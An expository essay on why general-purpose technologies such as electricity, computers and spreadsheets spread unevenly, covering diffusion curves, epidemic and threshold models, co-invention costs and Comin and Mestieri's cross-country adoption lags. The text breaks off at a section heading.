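# Why General-Purpose Technologies Spread Unevenly, and What Decides Whether Most People Learn to Use Them

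## What a general-purpose technology is, and what counts as uptake

A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy and leads to further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Some countries and firms get such technologies decades before others. Even where nearly everyone has one, people differ a great deal in what they can do with it.

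An office computer usually has both a word processor, for writing and laying out text, and a spreadsheet, a grid of cells holding numbers and formulas that calculate new numbers from them. The two programs together brought personal computers into office work at the end of the 1970s, according to *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010). Yet far fewer people can write a formula than a letter. *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (Eurostat, 2026) reports that among girls aged 16 to 19 in the European Union who use the internet, 75.2 per cent had used a word processor in the three months before a 2025 survey, and 24.4 per cent had used the advanced features of a spreadsheet. The comparison is rough, since someone who can write a formula may have had no reason to do so in those three months. But neither the price of the computer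 nor the age of the programs can explain the gap, because both programs run on the same computer and came into office use at the same time.

### Three criteria

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed what is now the standard definition in *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper published in a journal in 1995. The technology must be pervasive, used by many industries because it performs a generic function they all need. It must have room to improve for a long time, so that the function gets cheaper or better and reaches industries that could not afford it before. It must also have what the two economists call innovational complementarities, meaning that each advance in the technology makes research in the industries using it more productive, and inventions in those industries make further advances in the technology more worthwhile.

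Electric motors meet all these conditions. Their generic function is continuous rotary motion, which steam engines had supplied earlier. It was far from obvious that so many trades would use it, since sewing, polishing and cutting were done by hand. As power became cheaper, manufacturers found ways to mechanize those jobs. Much of the gain from electric motors then came from rearranging the factory floor. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so they had to stand close to it, whereas electric machines could go wherever the work required. Even so, motors took about three decades to displace steam in American factories.

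The generic function of computing is binary logic, the switching of simple on-off elements. A washing machine moves parts and opens valves in a set order, which a circuit can control just as a mechanical timer can. Circuits were at first a wasteful way to do this, but then their price collapsed. A kilobit of memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent about two decades later. Banks, among the earliest buyers of mainframe computers, wrote most of their own software for processing transactions and changed their procedures to suit it.

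The banks' software and new procedures are examples of complements, which are the skills, equipment, procedures and institutions that a technology needs to be of much use. Nelles, Salihu and colleagues give older examples in *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*. Gas lighting first needed ways to store and transport gas, and steam was of little use to industry until there were enough kinds of machine for it to drive. Users' part of this work is to fit a general technology to a particular job or organisation, which economists call co-invention.

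Co-invention can fail. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, report a study by Dranove and colleagues of hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health-computing specialists were more likely to cut their costs, though only after several years. Hospitals without many such specialists nearby had substantially higher costs and little benefit even after six years, but a count of adopters would not distinguish between the two groups.

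The boundary between one general-purpose technology and the next is partly a matter of convention. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat semiconductor electronics as the general-purpose technology of the age, while Bresnahan and Yin count the mainframe and the personal computer separately. Either way, spreadsheets and word processors are general tools built on computing. People in almost any trade can use them, but their speed, price and reach depend on the computers they run on. A general-purpose technology can be everywhere while a tool built on it is not, so uptake should be counted separately for each tool. Artificial intelligence is the newest candidate for a general-purpose technology. Agrawal and colleagues make the working assumption that it is one, pointing to the growth of AI patents and to job postings that mention AI in many industries.

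### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

On a graph against time, the share of a population that has adopted a technology usually traces a stretched letter S. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again as it nears a final level. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts. Hybrid corn comes from crossing unlike strains, and it yielded some 15 to 20 per cent more than the seed farmers had used before. The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

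share at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *b* sets the speed and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later in time. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches half its ceiling, at *t* = −*a*/*b*. If time is measured in years, adoption takes four years to climb from 12 to 88 per cent of the ceiling when *b* is 1, and eight years when *b* is 0.5.

The ceiling matters most for explaining who never adopts a tool. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that by 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt were planting close to 100 per cent of their corn acreage with hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the figure had settled at roughly 30 to 60 per cent. Yields there were low and erratic, and hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. Griliches attributed the lower ceiling to this limited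 profitability, not to the farmers' poverty. The ceiling could rise if breeders produced better hybrids or the market for corn improved.

A ceiling is the level at which adoption settles under present conditions. Adoption may settle there because everyone who would gain from the tool already has it, or because something, such as the effort of learning, keeps out people who would gain. The curve looks the same in both cases. If the use of spreadsheet formulas leveled off at a quarter of the population, we could not tell from the curve whether the other three quarters had no need of them or had given up.

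The meaning of a ceiling also depends on the unit counted. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) tracks the spread of internet addresses across countries and puts the ceiling at 0.32 addresses per person. That is about one address for a household of three, which is close to complete coverage of homes.

### Access, breadth, depth and competence

Uptake can mean four different things. Access means having the tool available. Breadth of use, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of people, firms or countries that use the tool at all. Depth of use, or the intensive margin, is how much those users do with it and how demanding their tasks are. Mass competence means that most adults can carry out the tool's central task without help.

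Traditional studies of adoption measured breadth. Comin and Mestieri (2013) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that these studies count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. This can hide how little an adopter uses it. In Griliches's account, almost none of the Iowa farmers planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, but a farmer with one trial field already counted as an adopter.

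National statistics combine how many people use a technology with how much each of them uses it. In Comin and Mestieri's example, the number of card payments per head is the share of people who have a card multiplied by the number of payments each cardholder makes. Electricity per head works the same way. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, but we cannot tell from that figure alone whether fewer Uruguayans had a connection or each used less.

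Diffusion often stops following an S-curve once the measure includes depth. Comin and Mestieri report that the logistic curve fit poorly in 53 per cent of 3,921 technology-country pairs. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which introduced the underlying data on about 115 technologies, reaches the same conclusion. More than half of the poor fits arose because the ceiling kept rising, as it did for televisions and personal computers. This is partly a result of how depth is measured, since a household's second television adds to the number of televisions but not to the number of adopters. Even so, the result suggests that change can continue after breadth stops growing.

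Depth of use also affects what a technology does to a job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes whether a worker uses a technology from how much the worker uses it. In its model, the technology supplements the worker while it takes up part of the working time, and fully replaces the worker once it is capable enough to take up all of it. A survey that asked only "do you use it?" would get the same answer at both stages.

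Electric light, driving and spreadsheets differ in how far access leads to use, skill and depth of use. Anyone who has electric light uses it and can do the central task, which is pressing a switch. Only depth of use varies much, from one bulb in a kitchen to a floodlit stadium. Wiring a house takes more skill, but most people leave that to an electrician.

Driving is widespread but takes lessons and a test. In England, 74 per cent of people aged 17 and over held a full car licence in 2025, according to the National Travel Survey's *NTS 2025* factsheet. Its disability figures show that, among adults without a disability, the main driver of a household car made an average of 1,027 trips in the year. Non-drivers in households with a car made 654, slightly fewer than the 678 made by people without a car. Non-drivers may differ from drivers in age, work or where they live, so not all of the gap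 is due to being unable to drive. Still, having a car in the household seems to do little for the mobility of someone who cannot drive it.

Fewer people use spreadsheets than have a computer at home, and fewer still use the advanced functions. In Spain, 83.8 per cent of households had a computer in 2025, according to the national statistics office's *Survey on Equipment and Use of Information and Communication Technologies in Households* (INE, 2025). An earlier round of the survey found that 40.6 per cent of people had used a spreadsheet and 21.2 per cent had used its advanced functions.

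### A test for mass competence

Using a tool has become a mass skill when more than half of all adults, including non-users, can do the tool's central task alone. For a car, the task is driving unaccompanied on public roads. For a word processor, it is writing, correcting and printing a letter, and for a spreadsheet, it is writing a formula that calculates a new figure from existing ones. Someone who only keeps a guest list in a spreadsheet therefore uses the program but fails the test. The test requires calculation because a spreadsheet adds that ability, whereas a word processor can also hold lists, though many people may want a spreadsheet for lists.

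It is harder to set a standard task for generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, because people use it for so many different things. A fair task would have to include noticing when the result is wrong. In Spain, it is unlikely that half the population could have done such a task in 2025. INE found that 37.9 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 had used these tools in the previous three months, so the share would have fallen short of half even if all of those users could do the task.

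People can pass the test without understanding the machinery. Nelles and colleagues remark that an accounting firm can see the value of a computer without knowing how a circuit board works. But people must show that they can use the technology, as a candidate does in a driving test, and most official figures do not measure this well. The United Nations (2024) indicator of digital skills, for example, includes "using basic arithmetic formulas in a spreadsheet" and counts people who did so in the last three months. It would count a clerk who typed in a formula that a colleague dictated, but might leave out an accountant back from a long leave.

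The thresholds are low as well. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes a method in which one self-reported activity in a skill area is enough for "at least basic" skill in it, and a basic rating overall requires that level in all five areas (ITU, 2025). Even so, the share of internet users who qualified for the overall rating ranged from 16 to 74 per cent across the eight countries with full data in ITU's *Internet users’ digital skills uneven* (2025).

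A tool that fails the test can still serve society well. Most adults cannot rewire a house, and that is not a problem. Bresnahan and Yin credit much of the American productivity growth of the 1990s to large company systems, databases and servers, which specialists build and other employees use without being able to program. If they are right, a technology can transform office work even if only a few people learn its harder skills. But the hospitals with electronic records did badly where those skilled people were missing. How many are enough depends on how easily everyone else can get their help. It is easier, for example, to ask a neighbour for an afternoon's help with formulas than for a lift every morning.

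### What each kind of evidence can answer

How many people use a tool (breadth), how deeply they use it (depth) and how well they use it (competence) are separate questions, and no single kind of evidence answers all three. National and industrial records go back two centuries and cover breadth and depth, but often combine them in one figure. Household and workplace surveys are strongest on breadth. They provide some evidence of depth when they ask how often people use a tool and for what, but they mostly rely on people's own accounts of their competence. Tests that set a task and mark the result provide the most direct evidence of competence.

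Saved files and usage logs provide the most detailed evidence of depth, such as whether a spreadsheet contains any formulas. But they leave out everyone who never opened the program, and they rarely show who helped. Histories of driving, typing or photography can follow a skill over generations, but many possible causes remain hard to separate. Laboratory studies separate causes better, but they usually last only an hour or two and involve beginners, so they can show whether a tool is easy to start using but not whether people keep using it. Field trials, in which researchers give machines or lessons to some people and not to others, can show whether either one changes breadth, depth or competence, provided that the researchers measured the outcome in question.

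## Theories of why people and firms adopt a tool or leave it

An S-shaped curve describes how a technology spreads but does not explain why some people adopt it years after others. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* surveys the explanations and singles out two. The first is that people take time to find out what the technology does and how to use it. The second is that people's goals and abilities differ, so the technology becomes worth having later for some than for others. A publicity campaign should help if the first explanation is right but do little if the second is.

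### Contact and thresholds

Economists call the first explanation the epidemic model, because it treats adoption like an infection. Users meet non-users, and some of the non-users take up the tool as a result. The number of new adopters therefore depends both on how many people already use the tool and on how many are left to reach:

growth in the share per year = *b* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

Here *x* is the share of people who have adopted, *K* is the ceiling, and *b* reflects both how often people meet and how persuasive those meetings are. If *K* is 100 per cent and *b* is 0.5, the share grows by 4.5 percentage points a year when it is at 10 per cent, by 12.5 points at 50 per cent, and by 4.5 points at 90 per cent. The solution to this equation is the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn.

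The model predicts that if two people would gain equally from a tool, the one who knows more users will adopt it first, and that non-users who would gain become rare once a tool has been around long enough. Spreadsheets seem to contradict the second prediction, because most office workers have heard of them and yet non-users who would gain are still common. Knowing how to write a formula passes from person to person much less easily than the news that formulas exist, so a defender of the model could say that the useful information is still spreading.

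In the second explanation, the threshold or probit model, each person adopts a tool when its benefit to them exceeds its cost. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits a 1969 paper by the economic historian Paul David with showing how differences among adopters produce S-shaped curves. Suppose the hours a tool would save each person follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the time needed to learn it falls steadily. When learning takes 160 hours, 2 per cent of people adopt the tool. The share rises to 16 per cent at 130 hours, 50 per cent at 100, 84 per cent at 70 and 98 per cent at 40. Adoption follows an S-curve even though nobody in the example influences anybody else.

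The two models can even give exactly the same curve. If the benefits follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like the usual bell curve, and the number of hours needed to adopt the tool falls by *g* each year, the threshold model also yields a logistic curve. Its speed *b* is *g*/*s*, where *s* measures how widely the benefits vary. So an economist who finds that *b* is 0.5 may have measured how strongly people persuade each other or how fast the hours needed fell, and a better fit to the curve cannot show which.

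The models differ over what happens when the cost stops falling. In the threshold model, adoption stops too, even if everyone knows about the tool, because the remaining people would gain less from it than it costs. Hybrid corn on the dry western edge of the Corn Belt seems to fit this model, since adoption levelled off where the seed was profitable only on the better land. The epidemic model can reproduce that ceiling only if someone supplies the value of *K* from outside the model.

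### Waiting for a better or cheaper version

Even when a tool is worth learning now, waiting can be better. Imagine a program that takes 40 hours to learn and has an even chance of suiting an office's records. If it suits them, it will save 100 hours over its life, 20 of them in the first year. If it does not, it will save nothing. Learning it now has an expected gain of 10 hours, which is half of 100 minus the 40 hours of study. Now suppose that a year of watching other offices would show whether the program works. An office that waits loses the first year's saving but avoids studying a useless program. If the program works, the office gains 40 hours, which is the remaining 80 hours of savings minus the 40 hours of study. Because there is an even chance of this, the expected gain from waiting is 20 hours, twice the gain from learning now.

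Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting. It arises when people cannot undo an investment. Learning is an extreme case because nobody can recover 40 hours of study, whereas a firm can sell a machine it regrets buying. The theory predicts that free trials, rentals and refunds will speed up adoption where people are unsure of the benefit. News that a much better version is coming should slow adoption of the present one. The theory would be wrong about people who are unsure if neither these offers nor such news affected their decisions.

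Firms sometimes pay heavily to be able to go back to an old system if a new one fails. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied large American organisations that were replacing their central computers. Some moved quickly, while others waited for the new technology to mature. Those that switched often ran both systems side by side until they trusted the new one. This could mean duplicating equipment and software worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for many months. A beginner with spreadsheets can take the same precaution more easily by also adding up the first few columns by hand.

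### The cost of fitting a technology to the job

Co-invention can cost more than the technology itself. Bresnahan and Greenstein found an unusually good test of whether this cost decides who adopts first. In the early 1990s, many companies were moving from mainframes to client/server systems. A mainframe was a single large machine that ran all of a company's main programs. A client/server system uses desktop computers for the screens and simple analysis, and other computers on the network, called servers, to manage the databases.

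The co-invention theory predicted that the sites with the most complicated mainframe systems would be the last to switch, because they would have the most programs, job definitions and procedures to redesign. The trade press expected these sites to switch first. People in large organisations complained that mainframe systems were hard to use and change, so it reasoned that the sites with the most complicated systems had the most to gain.

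The two economists took 12,545 American sites that had used a mainframe in 1989 and followed them until 1994. They judged each site's complexity from the programs, typically about thirty, that its computing manager named as most important. Sites that mainly did scientific calculations, which have little to do with a company's procedures, switched first. Sites with complex databases and many connected users that had written much of their own software were the last to start. Expected waiting times for these two kinds of site differed by more than 25 per cent. Oil, chemical and electrical companies were among the early movers, and banks, insurers and local governments were among the late ones.

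Many more sites also started to switch than finished. By the end of 1994, at least 7,515 of the sites, or 60 per cent, had added server hardware, on a broad definition of a server, but only 1,857, or 15 per cent, had removed their last mainframe. A count of adopters would have shown the new technology spreading quickly through American companies, but not that most of those companies still ran the old one.

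The study also tested two popular explanations for why companies change computers so slowly. One was that suppliers such as IBM had locked their customers in. Sites that relied on their mainframe supplier's own software tended to start late, but they were not clearly slower to finish. The other was that computing departments obstructed change to protect their own position. At complex sites, a typical increase in the share of software written in-house lengthened the expected wait for a first server by 10 to 15 per cent, but it did not delay the removal of the last mainframe. Bresnahan and Greenstein weakly prefer the explanation that these departments needed time to work out how to rewrite their programs and could then go ahead.

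The main weakness of the test is that nobody measured how much each site stood to gain from the new systems. Complex sites may have had less to gain than the trade press supposed. If the trade press was right, the result rules out a threshold model in which only benefits differ between sites, but not one in which costs differ too. Co-invention is best understood as a theory of those costs.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that economists have since paid too much attention to the costs and too little to the particular benefits of each technology. They revisit Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein's study of internet use at 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Advanced systems for running a business internally were more common in large cities, where firms can find specialists to help with co-invention. Email and web browsing were more common in smaller places. They needed little expertise,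 and a remote firm gains more from cheap communication with the outside world. A theory based only on co-invention costs would not have predicted the result for email and browsing.

Co-invention may also mean settling who makes a decision. Agrawal and colleagues describe an AI model that predicted heart attacks better than the doctors in a hospital's emergency department. Doctors can order a stress test, which is cheaper and less invasive, or go straight to catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries. With rough pay-offs that the economists chose for illustration, doctors and administrators both prefer a stress test for a patient with a 15 per cent risk. At 50 per cent, doctors still prefer the stress test, but administrators prefer to go straight to catheterization. A hospital might turn down a more accurate model to avoid that disagreement.

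### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers started from the innovation itself and asked what made some innovations spread faster than others. Later editions of *Diffusion of Innovations*, a book that first appeared in 1962, list five attributes, all of them as potential users see them:

- relative advantage, or how much better the innovation is than what it replaces
- compatibility with people's habits, values and needs
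- complexity, or how hard it is to understand and use
- trialability, or how easily people can try it on a small scale
- observability, or how easily others can see the results

Complexity slows adoption, and the other four speed it up. Several correspond to the theories above. For instance, a trial reduces the value of waiting, and visible results make contact with users more persuasive. The technology acceptance model, a later theory that researchers test with questionnaires, explains adoption mainly by perceived usefulness and ease of use.

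Observability may help explain why spreadsheet formulas spread less than word processing. Anyone who receives a neatly corrected letter can see what a word processor does, but a printed budget shows only the totals, not the formulas behind them, and the reader may assume that a colleague added up the figures on a calculator.

The list predicts that, of two tools with equal advantages, the one that is easier to try will spread sooner. To test this fairly, researchers would have to rate both tools before either had spread, because once a product has failed it is easy to find an attribute on which it scored badly. The list also doesn't weight the attributes, so it can't be used to predict whether a tool that is very useful but very hard to learn will spread. Many people would describe programming as such a tool. A tool's relative advantage also varies from one user to another, so a single score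 can hide the differences that matter most for whether most people learn to use it.

### Certain effort against an uncertain saving

Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed a theory about a person's choice between doing a task by hand and automating it. He and Green published an early version in 1999, in *Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions*. *First Steps in Programming*, Blackwell's fuller account, treats attention as a currency, measured roughly as concentration added up over time. The cost of a task is the attention it takes. An investment is attention spent now in the hope of a reward, and the pay-off is the attention this saves later. The risk is the chance that the saving never comes, or that the attempt creates extra work.

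Blackwell applies the model to a wide range of activities, including setting a video recorder, because in each one people specify what a machine should do later instead of acting directly on what they see. Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, likewise count a teacher who writes a spreadsheet to track test scores as an end-user programmer, meaning someone who programs mainly to get their own work done. As an example of the risk, they cite a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in a spreadsheet formula.

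A simple case is a document that repeats the same spelling mistake. The writer can correct each one by hand, which is dull but safe. Search-and-replace may take seconds, but it may also change correct words or miss a mistake that begins with a capital letter. To choose well, the writer has to know how long the document is and how often the mistake occurs, and finding that out also takes attention. Blackwell's computer simulation of this task first scans the text and switches to search-and-replace only when the expected return is better, which may never happen in a short document. Similarly, some people used to stay up late to press "record" because they did not trust themselves to set the timer, or could not be bothered to learn how.

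The model predicts that the same person, with the same skills and software, will automate a long or frequent task and do a short or rare one by hand. If people were just as likely to use search-and-replace on a short document as on a long one, the model would be wrong. Blackwell reports that the simulation reproduced a range of user behaviour without assuming that some people can program and others can't. The model can therefore account for such behaviour, but a simulation of one small task is weak evidence that people really decide this way.

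### Learning or asking a colleague

This example applies the model to spreadsheet formulas, with illustrative numbers and hours standing in for attention. Suppose a calculation takes half an hour by hand and almost no time with a formula, and learning to write formulas takes 40 hours. An accountant does the calculation 200 times a year and a shop manager does it 10 times. A colleague who knows formulas will do it for either of them, but explaining what is needed and checking the result takes 12 minutes each time.

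| | Accountant | Shop manager |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations a year | 200 | 10 |
| Hours a year that a formula saves over working by hand | 100 | 5 |
| Hours a year that a formula saves over asking the colleague | 40 | 2 |

If no colleague is available to help, the accountant recovers the 40 hours spent learning in less than five months. The shop manager would need eight years, so it makes sense to keep working by hand. If better software or teaching cuts the learning time to 4 hours, the manager has a reason to learn, because the tool saves 5 hours in the first year. But if a colleague will help, learning saves the manager only 2 hours that year, which is less than the time spent learning.

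Learning can become worthwhile over a longer period, since saving 2 hours a year would make up for the manager's learning time after two years. That assumes the manager still does the same job and remembers how formulas work, though they are easy to forget when the task comes up less than once a month. The risk that the formulas will not work also counts against learning. If the manager has no colleague to ask and needs 4 hours to learn, the first-year gain disappears when that risk is more than one in five.

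Better formulas would not help the manager, because formulas already take almost no time and even a perfect tool could save no more than the 5 hours a year that the task takes by hand. So how often ordinary people face a task, and whether they can get someone else to do it, may matter more than the quality of the tool. This would help explain why driving became a mass skill, since many people travel every day and cannot keep asking for lifts. Most people seldom need a formula, and they can reuse a colleague's for months. How much office workers depend on such local experts is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

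The example treats the number of tasks as fixed, which probably understates the value of learning. A manager who can write formulas may start to compare suppliers or forecast sales, which would have been too tedious by hand. People who cannot use a tool have difficulty noticing the jobs they could do with it.

Generative AI can teach someone to write a formula, but it can also write the formula on request at any hour, which makes delegating easier. If it reduces the effort of delegating faster than the effort of learning, the model predicts that more formulas will be in use but fewer people will have a reason to learn to write one.

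### Telling the theories apart

A national adoption curve is not enough to distinguish between these theories. Waiting and co-invention also produce a slow start followed by faster growth, as early users remove the doubts and suppliers begin to sell ready-made versions of what those users had to build. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that sites that had not yet switched became more likely to do so over time. They took this as a sign that the new systems were becoming more attractive, but computing managers sharing news with each other could have had the same effect.

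Records of individuals are more useful, especially when they cover a sudden change. After a sharp price cut, the threshold model predicts a burst of adoption among people whose benefit lies between the new price and the old one, while the epidemic model predicts no burst because the cut does not change how many users people know. A campaign that informs everyone at once should produce a burst under the epidemic model, but little change under the threshold model if people already knew the facts. An announcement that the price will fall next year distinguishes waiting from a simple threshold, because only people who look ahead have a reason to put off buying.

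Data on who knows whom are hard to interpret. Farmers who plant a new seed soon after their neighbours may have learned from them, or may simply have the same soil. For some tools, such as the telephone, a third possible explanation is what economists call a network effect, meaning that the tool becomes more useful as more people have it. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by choosing at random who receives information or a subsidy, then tracking whether those people and their neighbours adopt the tool.

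A good way to test these two explanations of who learns formulas would be to study what happens when a helpful colleague leaves. On the epidemic view, the remaining coworkers should be less likely to learn, because they have lost someone who could have shown them how. In the learning-or-delegating example, those who often need formulas should be more likely to learn, because they can no longer hand the work over. A researcher would need to know what people could do before and after the colleague left, and how often they needed formulas.

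### Mistaken beliefs and imitation

All the calculations above assume that people have a fair idea of what they would gain. Critics of threshold models object that people often do not. The shop manager, who has never used a formula, can only guess at the saving and may give up on spreadsheets because of one bad afternoon with them years ago. People also copy each other, so two offices with identical work might end up with very different numbers of spreadsheet users because a respected manager in one of them happened to like the program.

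A defender of thresholds can reply that people act on the benefit they expect, even if they are wrong, and that they may weigh it against social drawbacks such as the embarrassment of asking for help. Blackwell similarly argues that some choices that look irrational to experienced programmers are reasonable given what the user has been through. Nelles and colleagues conclude from their case histories that firms' judgments of costs also depend on values, reputation, ambition and attitudes to risk, and that these can be harder to change than a lack of resources.

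The reply is correct, but it makes the theory much harder to refute. If beliefs and social drawbacks can take any value, we can explain any choice afterwards by saying that the expected benefit was above or below the person's threshold. To test the theory, researchers need to find out what people believe before they choose. They could ask shop managers how many hours a year they think formulas would save, tell some of them the true figure, and see who learns to use them. If the managers who had guessed too low then learned, a mistaken belief had held them back. If they still did not, the obstacle was probably the effort, the embarrassment or the colleague down the corridor.

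## Two centuries of national and industrial records

Governments and trade bodies were counting ships, spindles and telegrams long before anyone surveyed the people who used them. Some of these counts run long enough to follow a technology from its first users to its last. The counts also let us compare countries and industries that took up the same machine at very different times. But they don't show what a mill owner expected to gain from a new machine.

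### Rich countries adopt first

*Cross-Country Technology Adoption* (Comin and Hobijn, 2003) brings together data on 25 technologies in 23 of the world's leading industrial economies between 1788 and 2001. Most of the technologies came from a rich country, often the economic leader of the day, and rich countries adopted them first. Other countries followed and closed part of the gap, a pattern the two economists call trickle-down diffusion. After the Second World War, their measure of the speed of catching up rose from 10 to 13.7 per cent.

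New technologies took a long time to displace old ones, even in the leading countries. The first steamship dates from 1788, but steamships did not contribute more than sailing ships to the growth of the American merchant fleet until about 1875. Sailing ships disappeared from the merchant fleets of the countries in the study only in the 1960s.

Owners often keep old equipment until it wears out, but this cannot fully explain such delays. The Second World War destroyed so much of Germany's equipment that its steel output in 1946 was 86 per cent below the 1938 level, compared with 36 per cent in the rest of Europe. If old furnaces had been the only obstacle, Germany should have rebuilt with newer methods than its neighbours. Instead, it relied more than they did on the Bessemer process, which dated from the 1850s.

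Comin and Hobijn also found that, at a given income per head, countries tended to use a technology more if they had more pupils in secondary school, traded more, or had used the preceding technology heavily. Countries under military rule tended to use it less. Schooling mattered most for electricity, mass communications and personal computers. In textiles, steel and shipping, it made little difference or even went with lower use. For personal computers, the share of people with higher education was a better predictor than primary or secondary schooling.

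These results fit the idea that some technologies need skilled users and others do not, but they are weak evidence for it. A country with many graduates also has many offices, and national totals don't show whether the graduates were the ones using the computers. The sample is also limited to 23 countries that are all rich today, so it leaves out any country that started in a similar position and never caught up.

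### When a technology arrives and how much a country uses it

The evidence is less encouraging when it includes poor countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied how 139 countries adopted 25 technologies, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. The records measure either output, such as tons of steel, or equipment, such as the number of computers. From each country's adoption curve for each technology, Comin and Mestieri estimated the adoption lag, which is the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country, and the depth of use once it had arrived.

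Their method relies on a regularity in the data. If we plot the use of a technology relative to national income on a logarithmic scale, the curves for different countries have roughly the same shape, steep at first and then flatter. Some curves lie further to the right because the technology arrived later, and some lie lower because the country uses less of it. In simplified form, the equation is:

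ln(use / income) = *A* + *g* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *T* − *D*) + adjustments for productivity and period

Here *t* is the year, *T* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so the last logarithm depends on how many years the country has had the technology. The trend *g* and the curvature *c* are the same for every country, while *A* sets the height of the country's curve. In the model behind the equation, the curve flattens because new versions of a technology keep appearing, and later versions add less to output than earlier ones.

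Suppose that *c* is 1 and that 60 years have passed since the invention. A country that adopted the technology after 10 years has had it for 50, and the logarithm adds about 2 per cent a year to its use. A country that adopted it after 50 years has had it for 10, and the logarithm adds about 10 per cent a year. How quickly a curve is flattening therefore indicates when the technology arrived, even if the records begin some years later. Once both countries have had the technology for a long time, their use grows at nearly the same rate. The remaining vertical distance between the curves, corrected for the late adopter's older versions, is the difference in depth.

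In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) illustrate this with two comparisons. Steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years after Britain, whereas personal computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after the United States. But the vertical gap was larger for computers. Relative to income, it was about fivefold (1.6 on the logarithmic scale), compared with about two and a half times (0.9) for ships.

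The table below gives the averages for some of the 25 technologies. Its last column converts the logarithms in the 2017 paper into percentages of the average for 17 "Western" countries, which include Japan.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average depth of use (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
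| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank over time, and it shrank faster outside the West. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines put the lag for a technology invented in 1820 at about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. But non-Western countries fell further behind in how intensively they used technologies after adopting them. The trend line for their use falls from 55 per cent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24 per cent for one invented in 1983.

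The trend in depth is much less regular than the trend in lags. Year of invention accounts for only 11 per cent of the variation in depth among non-Western countries, and the table shows a wider gap for cars than for computers or the internet. The table's averages are only roughly comparable, because they include Western countries and the mix of countries differs between technologies. The safest conclusion is that the gap in depth was larger for most twentieth-century technologies than for those of the early nineteenth century. The evidence does not show that the gap widens with each new invention.

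A country's "depth" here, like electricity per head, reflects both how many people or firms use a technology and how much each uses it.

### How much of the income gap this explains

Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 3.9. When Comin and Mestieri put their trends in lags and depth into a model of economic growth, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95. They describe this as 75 per cent of the divergence (2.95 out of 3.9). If we count only the increase over the 1820 gap, the share is about two-thirds (1.95 out of 2.9).

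When only one trend changes at a time in the model, long adoption lags account for about half of the income divergence during the nineteenth century, because poor countries had to wait decades for the machines of the Industrial Revolution. The lags shrank in the twentieth century, which on its own would have helped poor countries catch up. If depth of use had stayed at its early level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

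The calculation rests on several strong assumptions. It assumes that the 25 technologies represent all the technologies of the past two centuries, and that each has the same weight in the economy. It assumes that the growth rate of the best available technology jumped in a single year, 1765, to a level that eventually raises incomes by 2 per cent a year instead of 0.2. It also assumes that the curvature *c* is the same everywhere, although tests did not reject this in 94 per cent of cases. Finally, it assumes that a country that is 10 per cent richer uses 10 per cent more of each technology, other things being equal.

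The last of these matters because poor countries might use less of a technology because they are poor. Comin and Mestieri estimated from American, British and French records that a 10 per cent rise in income went with a 16 to 20 per cent rise in use. With those figures, the share of the divergence falls from 75 to 67 per cent. Other changes to the model produced factors between 2.5 and 3.3, so the main result does not depend on any one of these choices.

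A more serious limitation is that the model takes each country's lag and depth as given. Bad roads, poor schools or expensive credit could keep both technology use and income low, and the low income would then appear in the model as an effect of technology. Comin and Mestieri do not claim to know why depth diverged. They considered whether newer technologies needed more capital or were more often general-purpose, but neither explanation looked promising. Institutional quality also seemed an unlikely cause, since it has become more similar across countries over the period.

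### Why factories had to be rebuilt

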